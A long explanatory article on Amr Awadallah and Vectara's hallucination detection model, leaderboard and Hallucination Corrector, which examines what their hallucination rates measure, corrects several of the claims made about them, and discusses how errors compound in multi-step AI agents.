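# Amr Awadallah on enterprise trust, hallucination correction and guardian agents

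## Who Awadallah is and what he means by hallucination

Amr Awadallah is a computer engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded Vectara, a company that sells software for building AI assistants on a business's own documents. He argues that the language models in these assistants will always make some things up, and that people who use them for medical diagnosis or legal work cannot accept even a small rate of this, so he thinks separate software must check what the models write and correct it. Vectara calls such software a guardian agent and released one, the Hallucination Corrector, in May 2025. Much of his argument depends on what counts as making something up, and his working definition is narrower than the everyday one.

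Awadallah studied at Cairo University and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford. Yahoo bought his first startup, Aptivia, and he worked at Yahoo from 2000 to 2008, according to *Amr Awadallah*, a speaker page from the technology conference HumanX. He then co-founded Cloudera, which sells tools for storing and analysing very large amounts of company data, and was its global chief technology officer for eleven years. According to Doha Forum's *Amr Awadallah*, he moved in November 2019 to Google, where he was vice president of developer relations for the cloud business. In 2020 he founded Vectara with Amin Ahmad and Tallat Shafaat. HumanX still listed him as chief executive for its April 2026 conference. But AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, describes Vectara as "now led by" Shafaat, and Vectara calls Shafaat chief executive in a customer story about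 the chipmaker Broadcom that cites a 2026 publication. The change probably came during 2026, but none of these sources gives its date or Awadallah's current role.

### Language models, retrieval and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces an answer by predicting likely next tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training leaves a good deal of information about the world in the model's internal settings, and Awadallah calls this information the model's "parametric knowledge". When someone asks an LLM a question without attaching any documents, it answers from this knowledge, much as a person answers from memory without a source to cite.

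Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding relevant passages in a document collection and giving them to the model to answer from. In *How do you fact-check an AI?*, a 2025 episode of The Stack Overflow Podcast, Awadallah described how one customer, a bottle manufacturer, uses it. When a factory machine broke down, the workers could not repair it themselves and might wait two days for a technician. The company loaded the machines' manuals and the technicians' records of past repairs into Vectara's system. A worker now photographs the machine, describes the fault and gets back instructions drawn from those documents. If the software calculates that a hallucination is likely, the worker gets a message to call the technician instead.

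Several models help produce such an answer. The first turns passages into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses these to find passages close to the question. A second sorts those passages, because the first finds relevant material well but ranks it poorly. An LLM then writes the answer, using either Vectara's own Mockingbird or a model from another company such as OpenAI or Google. Finally, a detection model compares the answer with the passages.

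An AI agent is a system in which a model plans steps and uses tools such as databases, browsers or file systems to carry out a task. Vectara reports that its platform can handle password updates and open support tickets for Broadcom's customers, as well as answer questions.

### Unsupported versus untrue

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean either a statement that is false about the world or one that departs from the text the model was given, whether or not it is true. Vectara's tools measure the second kind. In the notes to its detection model, the *hallucination evaluation model*, the company defines a hallucinated text as one "not supported by another text" and adds that the judgement always needs both texts.

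Taken strictly, this means that a model answering from memory cannot hallucinate, since there is no second text to depart from. Awadallah also uses the word more loosely. On The Stack Overflow Podcast he said that models hallucinate more when nobody supplies them with the facts, and there the word can only mean getting things wrong. He calls the narrower idea the "grounded hallucination rate", which is how often a model's output contains unsupported statements when it has been given the relevant documents. He explained that one gives the model "the truth, meaning the facts" and sees whether the response sticks to them. This description assumes that the documents are true, which they often will be, but the measurement does not test this.

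Awadallah has left the job of checking claims against the internet at large to companies such as Perplexity and Google. He calls it "a really hard unsolved problem" and gives the example of asking what Donald Trump said today, where much depends on interpretation. Vectara's software works on the data that an organisation already holds. This seems a sensible way to narrow the problem, because comparing two texts is much easier than establishing the truth, and a manufacturer can at least be expected to know which of its manuals are current.

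Awadallah's favourite comparison for the software is a publication's fact-checker, who catches what writers miss in their own work. The comparison is imperfect because a good fact-checker also calls people to find out whether the writer's notes were right, while Vectara's detector only checks the text against its source material.

### From HHEM to the factual consistency score

The detector is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which Vectara first released in November 2023. It takes two texts, the evidence (which Vectara calls the premise) and the text to judge (the hypothesis), and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 means the hypothesis very likely contains something the premise does not support, and a score near 1 means the two are consistent.

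HHEM is a classifier, a model trained to sort its inputs rather than generate text. The usual alternative was to show both texts to a general LLM such as GPT-4 and ask for a verdict. In *HHEM 2.1*, its announcement of a later version, Vectara objected that this is slow and expensive, and that one LLM judging another's work may create an "echo chamber". A checking method that ran on GPT-4 could take 35 seconds to process 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.6 seconds for HHEM-2.1 on a consumer graphics card. HHEM's accuracy is contested.

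In Vectara's product, the premise is the retrieved passages and the hypothesis is the LLM's answer. Vectara returns the result to the customer with each query as the "factual consistency score", and customers choose their own threshold for accepting an answer. VentureBeat reported that in the Hallucination Corrector, HHEM sits between the LLM that writes the answer and the model that repairs it, which runs only if the detected hallucination passes a set threshold.

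Vectara and Awadallah have explained the score differently. When the company launched it in March 2024, it described the score as calibrated, so that 0.98 means a 98% probability that the answer is factually consistent. On The Stack Overflow Podcast, Awadallah said that 100% means not a single word went beyond the facts, and 0% means the model "added a lot of things". His version measures how much the model added, rather than how likely it is that the model added nothing.

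The two readings differ in practice. On the probability reading, about two in a hundred answers that each score 0.98 should contain something unsupported, and the score doesn't show whether it is a stray adjective or the wrong dose of a drug. A score of 0.60 means a 60% chance that the whole answer is supported, not that three-fifths of it is correct. The probability reading is more exact and safer for a customer to use, provided the calibration holds on that customer's own documents. The launch announcement had no figures on that. Awadallah also said that Vectara scores each sentence separately, which would at least help a reader find the unsupported part.

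Vectara has several versions of HHEM. Anyone can download and run HHEM-2.1-Open, but the customer score uses an improved version that Vectara keeps on its own platform. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* names another commercial version, HHEM-2.3, as the one behind the company's public leaderboard. Outsiders can send texts to the commercial detector but cannot inspect its internals.

### What the leaderboard's rate counts

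Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* ranks LLMs by their grounded hallucination rate. In the original version, the company gave each model 1,000 short documents and asked it to summarise each one using only the facts in the document. Vectara counted only the 831 documents that every model summarised, because at least one model refused each of the other 169. The hallucination rate was the percentage of those summaries in which Vectara's detector found a hallucination. Vectara has since moved to a larger and harder set of documents.

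The unit counted is therefore the summary, so a summary with one invented date counts the same as one that is entirely invented. On 831 documents, a rate of 5% means about 42 flawed summaries.

Awadallah described the rate differently on the podcast. He said the best models of the previous year had a rate of about 5%, so "1 out of every 20 tokens" might be completely wrong. This is a substantial mistake, because the rate is the share of summaries that contain a hallucination, not the share of tokens that are wrong. If each token in a 100-token summary independently had a one-in-20 chance of being wrong, the chance of a clean summary would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and the leaderboard would show a hallucination rate above 99%. If instead 5% of 100-token summaries were flawed, and each of those contained a single invented phrase of five tokens, one token in 400 would be wrong.

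So that explanation makes the models of that period sound much worse than Vectara's own measurements did. His practical worry still holds, because a wrong dose in a summary matters to a clinician even if the other 95 tokens are correct. But estimating risk from the leaderboard requires counting whole answers, not tokens. The leaderboard also tests only how well a model summarises a document it has been given, whereas a company's own system has to find the right document first.

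### Glue, a red sky and a film director

Awadallah likes to tell a story in which someone asked Google's AI search how to stop the cheese sliding off a pizza, and it recommended super glue. Awadallah says this answer, which people took for a hallucination, was "a data lineage issue". Data lineage is the record of where a piece of data came from. He says a Reddit user had suggested the glue as a joke, other users had voted it up because it was funny, and the AI had repeated it.

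By his definition he is right. HHEM should give a high score if the Reddit post is the premise and the advice is the hypothesis. The definition is also convenient for a vendor, because errors that start in the documents become the fault of the customer's data. Awadallah does propose ways to deal with those errors. In the same interview he asked, "What if the sources are wrong?" and suggested linking every sentence to the passage behind it, so that a person who finds a mistake can correct it at the source. Vectara's customers can also set rules for ranking what the system retrieves, such as putting last month's personnel policy above last year's. In another of his examples, a customer review with 30,000 thumbs up ranks above a review with two. That rule would have put the glue post at the top, as he half acknowledged by adding an exception for sarcastic reviews, though he did not explain how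 the software would recognise them.

A second case comes from Suleman Kazi, who led machine learning work at Vectara. As VentureBeat paraphrased him, Kazi imagined an AI working through a science fiction novel in which the sky is red. A rigid correction system might change the red to blue and make a faithful account of the book inaccurate. VentureBeat's reporter concluded that correction requires an understanding of context. Vectara's definition gives a simpler answer, which doesn't require recognizing the book as science fiction. The novel is the premise, so "the sky is red" is supported, and a summary that made the sky blue would be a hallucination. The error Kazi described happens when the checking model relies on its general knowledge over the text it is supposed to be checking against.

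The third and most awkward case comes from Vectara's own HHEM 2.1 announcement, which includes a short passage about the film *Boyhood* giving the dates of filming and an outline of the story. A summary of the passage added that Richard Linklater directed the film and that Linklater and Vanessa Taylor wrote it. The company called this "clearly a hallucination" because the passage doesn't mention a director or a writer. HHEM-2.1 gave the summary a score of 0.2576, while the first public version had passed it with 0.9788.

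Linklater did direct *Boyhood*, but he wrote it without Taylor. The summary therefore added one true claim and one false one, and both count as hallucinations under the definition because neither was in the source. That may be the right policy for a regulated business, since an employee who cannot trace a statement to the company's documents has no quick way to tell whether it is true. However, the software will also flag some correct and useful information.

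HHEM measures "consistency with supplied evidence, rather than universal truth", as AI Engineer correctly puts it. Other organisations' descriptions are not always as accurate. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the score as measuring a model's tendency to produce "unsupported or false statements", but only "unsupported" is correct.

### What a high score guarantees

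A high factual consistency score means that the retrieved passages probably support everything in the answer. The score is useful because it would catch a repair step that the LLM invented, or a clause that isn't in the contract.

The check offers no protection if the system fetched the wrong passages. An answer about holiday entitlement can match last year's personnel policy word for word and score close to 1, yet be out of date. The check also tests only whether the documents support what the answer says, so it doesn't detect what the answer leaves out. If the manual for a bottling machine tells the worker to cut the power before opening the panel, an answer that omits this step but gets every other one right can still score well, because the manual supports each of its sentences.

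Vectara claimed more than this at the launch in 2024, when it told businesses they could use generative AI in critical products "without being worried about exposure to liabilities" from hallucinated answers. Even with a perfect detector, that promise could cover only hallucinations in Vectara's own sense, so it would not cover the worker at the bottling machine.

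## The argument that hallucination holds back business use of AI

Awadallah's case for checking software starts from a claim about why companies need it. His interviews and press statements from 2025 add up to roughly this argument:

1. Language models are probabilistic, so they will always make some things up.
2. Medicine, law and some other fields cannot accept even the small rate that will remain.
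3. The resulting "trust deficit" keeps companies from relying on AI.
4. AI agents make things worse, because a mistake in one step carries over into the next.

The first claim comes from Awadallah's interview with The New York Times in May 2025. The Week's *AI hallucinations are getting worse* quotes him as saying that AI systems "will always hallucinate" and "That will never go away". TechIntelPro's *Vectara Launches Hallucination Corrector for More Reliable AI Agents* credits him with the phrase "trust deficit". The point about agents comes from his colleague Eva Nahari, who told VentureBeat that agent workflows "exponentially amplify" mistakes. The argument may still be right, but there is reason to check it because Vectara sells a remedy for these problems.

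### Why the rate would never reach zero

Turing Post (2025) asked Awadallah whether anyone could eliminate hallucinations completely. He answered, "Not with the current transformer architecture," the neural network design behind nearly all LLMs. He called these networks "inherently probabilistic" and said a probabilistic system always has some chance of error. The only alternative he could name was symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. He thinks it is more accurate but extremely hard to scale.

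This argument is weaker than it seems. A probabilistic system can be wrong once in 200 answers or once in a billion, and nobody would build a business on catching errors as rare as one in a billion. Randomness isn't the root cause of the errors either. A developer can set a model to always pick the most likely next token, and it may then give the same wrong answer every time.

In spring 2025, Awadallah told The Stack Overflow Podcast that he thought grounded hallucination rates would level off at around 0.5%. He told Turing Post that "maybe" they would get down to 0.5%. He didn't explain in either interview how he arrived at the figure, which seems to be based on the trend on his company's leaderboard.

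### What happened to the 0.5% forecast

Vectara's first tests, in late 2023, found that chatbots made something up in 3% to 27% of summaries, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Sources*, a blog post that draws heavily on the Times article. The lowest rate on the leaderboard then changed as follows:

| Date | Documents | Detector | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 1,000, short | HHEM-1.0 | 3% |
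| April 2025 | 1,000, short | HHEM-2.1 | 0.7% |
| August 2025 | 1,000, short | HHEM-2.1 | 0.6% |
| Late 2025 | over 7,700, up to 32,000 tokens | commercial HHEM | 3.3% |

Only the two middle rows can be compared with each other. Vectara changed the detector after the first row, and it also changed the documents and the prompt before the last. About half of the new articles are complex, such as a manual passage on how the pins of an electronic device set its boot order. The new prompt tells the model not to infer and to keep the summary under a fifth of the original's length. Vectara expected higher rates from the harder test, so the jump to 3.3% doesn't mean that models got worse.

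By August 2025 the best model had a measured hallucination rate of 0.6%, close to where Awadallah said progress would stop. Vectara then retired the test, partly because the top models had bunched together, so nobody can score his forecast. The bunching could mean that models were nearing a floor, or that the test had become too easy to separate them. The counts were also tiny. On 831 documents, 0.7% is about six flawed summaries and 0.6% is about five. A handful of false alarms from the detector could produce an apparent floor of that size even if the models had stopped hallucinating altogether.

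Vectara's own researchers have shown that a model's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the test. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) built FaithJudge, in which an LLM judges a new output after seeing examples of hallucinations that people have marked. It covers question answering and turning data into prose as well as summarising. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had a rate of 0.8% on the April 2025 leaderboard. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists its FaithJudge rate as 12.52%, and that of the best model listed, Gemini-2.5-Flash, as 6.26%. A buyer who hears "0.5%" should therefore ask which task and judge produced it.

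### Reasoning models

In early 2025 the trend seemed to reverse for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 hallucinated in 14.3% of summaries, compared with 3.9% for its ordinary model V3. OpenAI's o3 reached 6.8%. OpenAI's own tests found much higher error rates. In those tests, o3 was wrong on 33% of questions about public figures and 51% of more general questions, while the smaller o4-mini was wrong on 48% and 79%.

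These figures measure different things, though press coverage grouped them together. OpenAI asked its models for facts from memory, while Vectara gave models the source document. OpenAI spokeswoman Gaby Raila replied that hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" and that the company was working to reduce the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini.

The word "inherently" holds up fairly well. o3-mini-high is a reasoning model, and it was among the best on the old leaderboard. It is probably the "03" that Awadallah praised on the podcast for a rate near 0.8%, since o3 did much worse. In *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, the University of Hong Kong's business school ranked GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode first of 37 models at avoiding hallucinations. But the reasoning models did badly again on Vectara's harder test. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all had rates above 10%, and Gemini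 3 Pro, then new, had a rate of 13.6%. All of these models have since had successors.

Length may be part of the explanation. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that reasoning reduced hallucinations on a test of long, specialised conversations, but that models which reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, leaving more room for error. Since the leaderboard counts flawed summaries, a model that writes longer summaries can do worse even if its individual claims are just as reliable.

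### Guessing on exams

Awadallah has a second explanation for hallucination, which is in some tension with the word "always". On the podcast he compared models to students who guess at random on a multiple-choice exam because wrong answers carry no penalty. He said developers of consumer models reward them for answering as much as possible, because "I don't know" makes a model look bad. Vectara trained its Mockingbird model with a penalty for wrong answers, so that it would avoid answering when it didn't have the answer.

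Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, made the same comparison in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) and worked out the mathematics. Some errors begin in a model's first training on raw text. If a person's birthday appears only once in that text, the model has no pattern from which to infer it, and a model that always answers will often be wrong about such facts. These errors persist through later training and testing because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

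Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

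Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. A program with a list of stored answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. This strictly refutes "always", but such a program would be little use to a doctor with a new patient. A business cares about how many questions a system can answer at an acceptable error rate. Awadallah's own product gives up some answers to avoid errors when it sends the factory worker to a technician. Asked on the podcast whether this gave him zero hallucination, he said no, because the hallucinations still happen and "we're catching them".

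Models can get better at declining to answer without learning anything new. *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, describes a benchmark that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of the questions correctly and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55%, yet their scores were 16 and 33. That implies the older model answered about 40% of the questions wrongly and the newer one 22%. But knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model admit ignorance more often. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 knew more than its peers but admitted ignorance less often, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*.

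The exam analogy fits questions answered from memory better than it fits Vectara's business. On the leaderboard, the model is given the whole document, and Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate, so declining doesn't raise it. Models still add details that the document lacks. They need to leave out the doubtful sentences, and a model that has only learned when to refuse a question may not have learned to do that.

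### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of an error that nobody catches. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%. At 5% per step, it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

This is serious, but "exponentially" is the wrong word. At an error rate of 0.5% per step, going from 20 steps to 40 raises the risk of a mistake from 9.5% to 18%, slightly less than double. An agent has a 50% chance of making a mistake within about 138 steps at that rate, compared with about 14 steps at 5%.

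The assumption that errors are independent is convenient but often false. Errors may cluster, for example when one badly scanned contract causes mistakes in every step that uses it. Clustering lowers the chance that a given run contains any error, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. With an average error rate of 0.5% per step, the risk of at least one error over 20 steps could be anywhere from 0.5%, if all the errors fall in the same runs, to 10%, if no run has more than one.

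One mistake can also lead to others. *HalluHard*, the benchmark of long conversations that The Decoder described, found that on certain tasks models hallucinate more in later turns, and it links this to models building on their own earlier output. If later mistakes become likelier only after a first one, the 9.5% figure is still correct, but the runs that go wrong will contain more mistakes. If accuracy falls as the job gets longer, even without an earlier mistake, 9.5% is too low.

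Later steps can also repair earlier ones. A program with a bug may fail its tests, and a search for an invented customer number will return nothing, so the agent can go back and try again. If later steps catch four in five errors, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 0.5% to 0.1% per step, and the risk of at least one over 20 steps falls to about 2%. At a starting rate of 5% per step, the 20-step risk falls from 64% to about 18%. Catching an error doesn't help once the agent has sent the email or paid the refund, so the compounding argument is strongest for agents that act on the outside world with no feedback. The argument also leaves out planning errors, such as choosing the wrong tool.

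### Whether half a percent is too much

Awadallah thinks a hallucination rate of 0.5% is "amazing" for consumer uses such as writing marketing copy or a novel. For a medical diagnosis, a legal brief, maintaining factory equipment or a government investigation "to arrest somebody", he said "no, no, no". When Vectara launched its corrector, he said that models fall "distressingly short" of the accuracy that highly regulated industries require, CIO Dive reported. He didn't specify the accuracy required.

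Awadallah also did not give the error rate of the people who do this work now. Technicians misread manuals and lawyers miscite cases, so a hospital choosing a system should compare the mistakes it would make using the system with those it makes already. His own examples support this comparison. The bottle factory's alternative was a two-day wait for a technician. He says the aim is to bring average workers close to expert level, and a tool that is wrong once in 200 answers might easily do better than an average worker with only the manual. When people in his audiences insist they would never let AI tell them how to do their jobs, he asks who has used Google Maps in the last month, and every hand goes up. Drivers accept an occasional wrong turn because they still navigate better with the app than without it.

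Even if AI makes fewer errors than a person, that might not be enough. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* pointed out that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch, whereas readers miss a false but plausible citation or an error in a mostly correct summary. It also described a 2026 Yale study in which first-year medical students revised their clinical notes using AI drafts. The students generally maintained the quality of their notes, but the AI drafts often left out important details such as how long a symptom had lasted. A fair comparison between AI and people would therefore have to consider how serious the errors are and how many of them someone notices in time.

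Awadallah partly concedes this. He told Turing Post that if software could flag the doubtful sentence in a 20-page report for a person to review, and this happened only 0.5% of the time, it would be "something we can live with". He objects, then, to errors that come without a warning, so his position depends mostly on how good the warnings are.

### What holds companies back

There is some evidence for a trust deficit. In a Pegasystems survey published in February 2025 and cited by CIO Dive, more than a third of employees said that AI-produced work was not as good as their own. Laura Heisman of the software company Dynatrace said on a conference panel that customers in every industry ask whether they can trust AI and whether they can stop it when it is wrong (Oreskovic, *Citi, Ford, and Experian share their strategies for scaling AI agents*, June 2026).

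But the companies on that panel were using AI. Citi registers, monitors and audits every agent through one central system, and the bank's Nikhil Joshi said this lets it move faster in the long run. Experian records who created each agent and which data it may use. At Ford, designers use AI to write trial code for new car features, and if a feature proves worthwhile, engineers rewrite the code from scratch before it goes into a car. These companies responded to worry about errors by choosing where to use AI and adding controls, rather than by avoiding it. But they are only a few large firms describing themselves, and their accounts don't show how many others have stayed away from AI.

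Fewer hallucinations may not remove the worry. UNC Executive Development's *Closing the Trust Gap in the Era of AI Hallucinations* observed that the newest models hallucinate less often and less obviously, but that the trust gap remains. Many users, however, trust AI too much. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) described a newspaper's summer reading list full of invented books, and a database that had logged more than 30 legal decisions in May 2025 alone involving lawyers' use of hallucinated material.

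Given this, a more modest version of Awadallah's claim is easier to defend: errors make AI less valuable to companies but don't stop them from adopting it. Axios noted that checking the output can use up the time the tool saved. Pratik Verma, whose company Okahu also sells help with hallucinations, told the Times that not dealing with errors properly "basically eliminates the value" of systems meant to automate work. This would explain why a company might use AI widely and still pay for something that reduces the checking.

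On the podcast, Awadallah himself named a different obstacle: company data is "a mess everywhere", full of duplicates and wrong versions. He called cleaning it up "the impediment actually in front of everybody" and expects it to take a very long time. A hallucination detector can't do this because it treats the documents as correct.

Others in the industry point to further obstacles. According to Web Summit's *When AI sounds right but is wrong*, Awadallah's co-founder, Shafaat, argues that an agent's quality can "drift" even when its model and instructions stay the same, because the information around it keeps changing. In an interview with the IEEE Computer Society, an engineer named Debnath blamed the gap between demonstrations and real use. Someone giving a demonstration asks for a meeting at 3 p.m., while a real user wants one next week but not on Tuesday, and the agent has to sort out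 time zones and several people's calendars before booking it.

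## How the Hallucination Corrector works and how well

A business that wants fewer hallucinations has four broad options. It can prevent some by retrieving better passages or using a model trained to stay close to the retrieved text. It can detect them with a classifier such as HHEM, which scores an answer but doesn't change it. It can suppress doubtful answers, as the bottle factory's system does when it sends a worker to the technician. Or it can correct the answer and deliver the new version.

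Suppression and correction have different drawbacks, and the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both can raise measured accuracy under different denominators. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, declines 100 and answers 890 of the others correctly. It is right in 98.9% of its answers but on only 89% of the questions. Correction is attractive because a good corrector would raise both figures, but a bad one would damage answers that were already right.

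Vectara's Hallucination Corrector uses post-editing, in which a second model edits the finished answer. The LLM that wrote the answer doesn't change, so a customer can use the corrector with other companies' models.

### From answer to corrected answer

When HHEM flags an LLM's answer, the corrector compares that answer with the retrieved passages. It returns an explanation of what the passages don't support and a minimally edited version of the answer, Suleman Kazi told VentureBeat. If the corrector finds nothing wrong, it returns the text unchanged, according to Vectara's *Correct Hallucinations API Definition*. An answer that HHEM flagged by mistake can therefore be left as it was.

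*Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Jain, Kazi and Mendelevitch, 2024) explains that the research version did not see the user's question. This was a limitation because nobody can check an answer like "No, only in the first 30 days" against a returns policy without knowing what the customer asked. The product now accepts the question as an optional input, which Vectara says improves accuracy.

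The survey argues that the value of a revision depends on what information the second pass has that the first did not. The corrector gets the same passages as the LLM that made the mistake, so any advantage has to come from the corrector's narrower job. This is plausible, since comparing two texts is easier than writing a good answer from several documents.

Vectara's documentation illustrates the process with the Treaty of Versailles. The source says that the treaty was signed on June 28, 1919, and that the United States played a major role. The answer dates the signing to 1920 and names France, Britain, Italy and Japan as the main negotiators. The corrected version changes the year to 1919 and replaces Japan with the United States. But it still names France, Britain and Italy and says that the treaty officially ended the First World War. None of this is in the source, so the corrected text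 still contains hallucinations by Vectara's own definition. The example was probably written by hand, since the sample request uses a parameter name that the same page warns will cause an error. Even so, it shows how easily a reader who knows some history can miss an unsupported statement.

### *Easy A* and the dating website

The research post shows real outputs, including some failures. One source text was a single sentence giving the year, genre, director, writer and cast of the film *Easy A*, but not its plot. Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small open model, made up a plot in which a student played by Emma Stone is dumped by her boyfriend, played by Stanley Tucci, and looks for someone new on a dating website. (In the film, Tucci plays her father.) The corrector removed the break-up but kept the dating website, so the result was shorter but still almost entirely invented.

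Jain and colleagues blamed the model's habit of making the smallest changes that will fix a text and keeping the overall structure, which means it isn't suited to deleting or adding large pieces. A small edit can fix one wrong date, but when nearly everything in a summary is made up, small edits aren't enough, and the corrector should write a new sentence or return nothing. Vectara's product documentation page *Hallucination correction* says that corrected summaries keep their intended meaning, but that is the wrong goal when the meaning is invented.

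The diagnosis explains only some of the examples. Of the five Falcon summaries in the post, the corrector clearly failed on two, *Easy A* and *Soul Food*. In the other three, it replaced most of the text with something the source supported. Falcon's summary of *Poseidon*, for example, gave the wrong year and described a shipwreck that the source didn't mention, and the corrector substituted a sentence about the film's budget and box office. So the model could make large changes, but not reliably.

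The current product can return an empty text to recommend deleting the whole answer. Vectara's example is an answer that cites a "Martian Guide to Humanity" for the claim that the Earth has three moons.

### The first tests

Jain and colleagues ran summaries by 15 models from Vectara's leaderboard through the corrector and compared the "factuality rate" (one minus the hallucination rate) before and after. The rate rose for both strong and weak models, with the largest gains for the weak ones. The analysis left out about 100 incomplete Falcon responses.

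They also used three public datasets:

- FAVABENCH contains errors of several set types that ChatGPT inserted on request.
- NonFactS contains errors from a small model that had to write from incomplete information.
- RAGTruth contains errors that LLMs made naturally and that people then marked by hand.

RAGTruth is the most informative of these, because natural errors tend to be subtler than planted ones. The corrector improved the factuality rate of its summaries from Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The GPT models' summaries already scored well and still did after correction. The post shows all these results in charts without listing the values.

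To check that the corrector wasn't rewriting everything, the researchers compared each summary with its corrected version using ROUGE, which measures shared wording, and BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. A score of 1 on either means a perfect match. The scores were high for most leaderboard models and lower on FAVABENCH and NonFactS, where the planted errors were easier to find and the corrector changed more. These scores measure only how much a text changed, so a corrector that replaced the right dose of a drug with the wrong one would still score close to 1.

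A bigger weakness is that HHEM was the only measure of whether the corrected summaries were better. Tamber and colleagues also disclose that Vectara trained the open version of HHEM partly on RAGTruth's training set. The researchers tested the corrector on a separate part of RAGTruth, but HHEM may still be more accurate there than on a customer's contracts.

### HCMBench and its three judges

Vectara released a better test with the product in May 2025. Vectara's *HCMBench* describes the test as an open toolkit for comparing hallucination correctors, with four datasets: RAGTruth, FAVABENCH, FaithBench and FACTS Grounding. Each item pairs a source text with an LLM's response to it. The corrector edits the response, and another model can then split the result into short factual claims for judges to check separately. As a baseline, the toolkit includes an "identity" corrector that returns every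 response unchanged.

Vectara evaluated its own corrector using three models as judges. Two of them, the open version of HHEM and another company's detector, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, checked the claims one by one. The third, Meta's general LLM Llama-3.3-70B, judged the whole response. Vectara reported a score based on the majority vote. It tested a small version of the corrector, which customers can run on their own machines, and a stronger one that runs only on Vectara's service. Both beat the baseline by what the company called "a great margin".

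This is a clear improvement on the 2024 tests, because two of the three judges come from outside Vectara and anyone can run the code. The baseline also shows how much of a good score comes from the original responses. But all three judges are models, and their votes measure only whether the remaining text is supported, not whether the corrector kept useful content. HCMBench includes ROUGE to check for that, with the limits already described.

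### Where "less than 1%" came from

At the launch, Vectara said the corrector had been "shown to consistently reduce hallucination rates" to less than 1% for LLMs with fewer than 7 billion parameters. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.) Vectara named no test in the announcement, and VentureBeat repeated the claim without naming one either. SiliconANGLE's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* (2025) gave a more exact figure of about 0.9% from "initial testing".

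The likely origin is a single result in Vectara's *Introducing Mockingbird 2*, which reports that the company's own LLM, combined with the corrector, had a hallucination rate of 0.9% on the original leaderboard. The combined system, called Mockingbird-2-Echo, has fewer than 10 billion parameters, and only three models, all much larger, did better at the time. This result would also explain the launch claim that small models could match the flagships from Google and OpenAI.

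The 0.9% hallucination rate is a good result for a small system, but it doesn't establish the claim. "Consistently" and "LLMs" imply several models, but the result is for one, Mockingbird 2, which Vectara had trained specifically to answer from documents. No published test shows the corrector lowering the rate to under 1% across a range of models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. The result also doesn't show how much the corrector contributed, since Mockingbird 2 may have had a low rate without it.

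The leaderboard was also an easy test. A rate of 0.9% means seven or eight flawed summaries out of 831. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored about the same on it but did far worse on FaithJudge, so a buyer shouldn't expect Mockingbird-2-Echo to stay below 1% on harder work.

### When the detector grades its own work

Vectara's product uses HHEM to select which answers to correct. If HHEM also measures the hallucination rate afterwards, the errors it misses stay uncorrected and are left out of that rate.

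An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are flawed. The detector catches 40 of the flawed answers and wrongly flags 95 sound ones, so it reports a hallucination rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 5%. The corrector then edits all 135 flagged answers, about 70% of which were sound, until each one passes. The detector now reports 0%, but the ten flawed answers it missed remain, so the true rate is at least 1%, and higher if any edited answer passes with an old error or a new one. The reported rate has fallen by 13.5 percentage points, while the true rate has fallen by at most four.

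The example is deliberately more extreme than the process Kazi described, which has one round of correction instead of editing until an answer passes. The 2024 tests were also less circular than the example, because the corrector processed every summary and HHEM only graded the results. The 0.9% result is closer to the example, because Vectara presents HHEM as part of the hallucination controls that work with Mockingbird 2, and HHEM also calculates the leaderboard scores.

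Using the same detector to select answers for editing and to grade the edits creates a problem similar to the "echo chamber" that Vectara criticized in LLM judges when it announced HHEM 2.1.

### How accurate the detectors are

The size of the problem depends on how often detectors are wrong. Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed texts the detector flags and the share of sound texts it passes. Random guessing scores 50%. The detector in the invented example catches 80% of flawed answers and passes 90% of sound ones, so its balanced accuracy is 85%.

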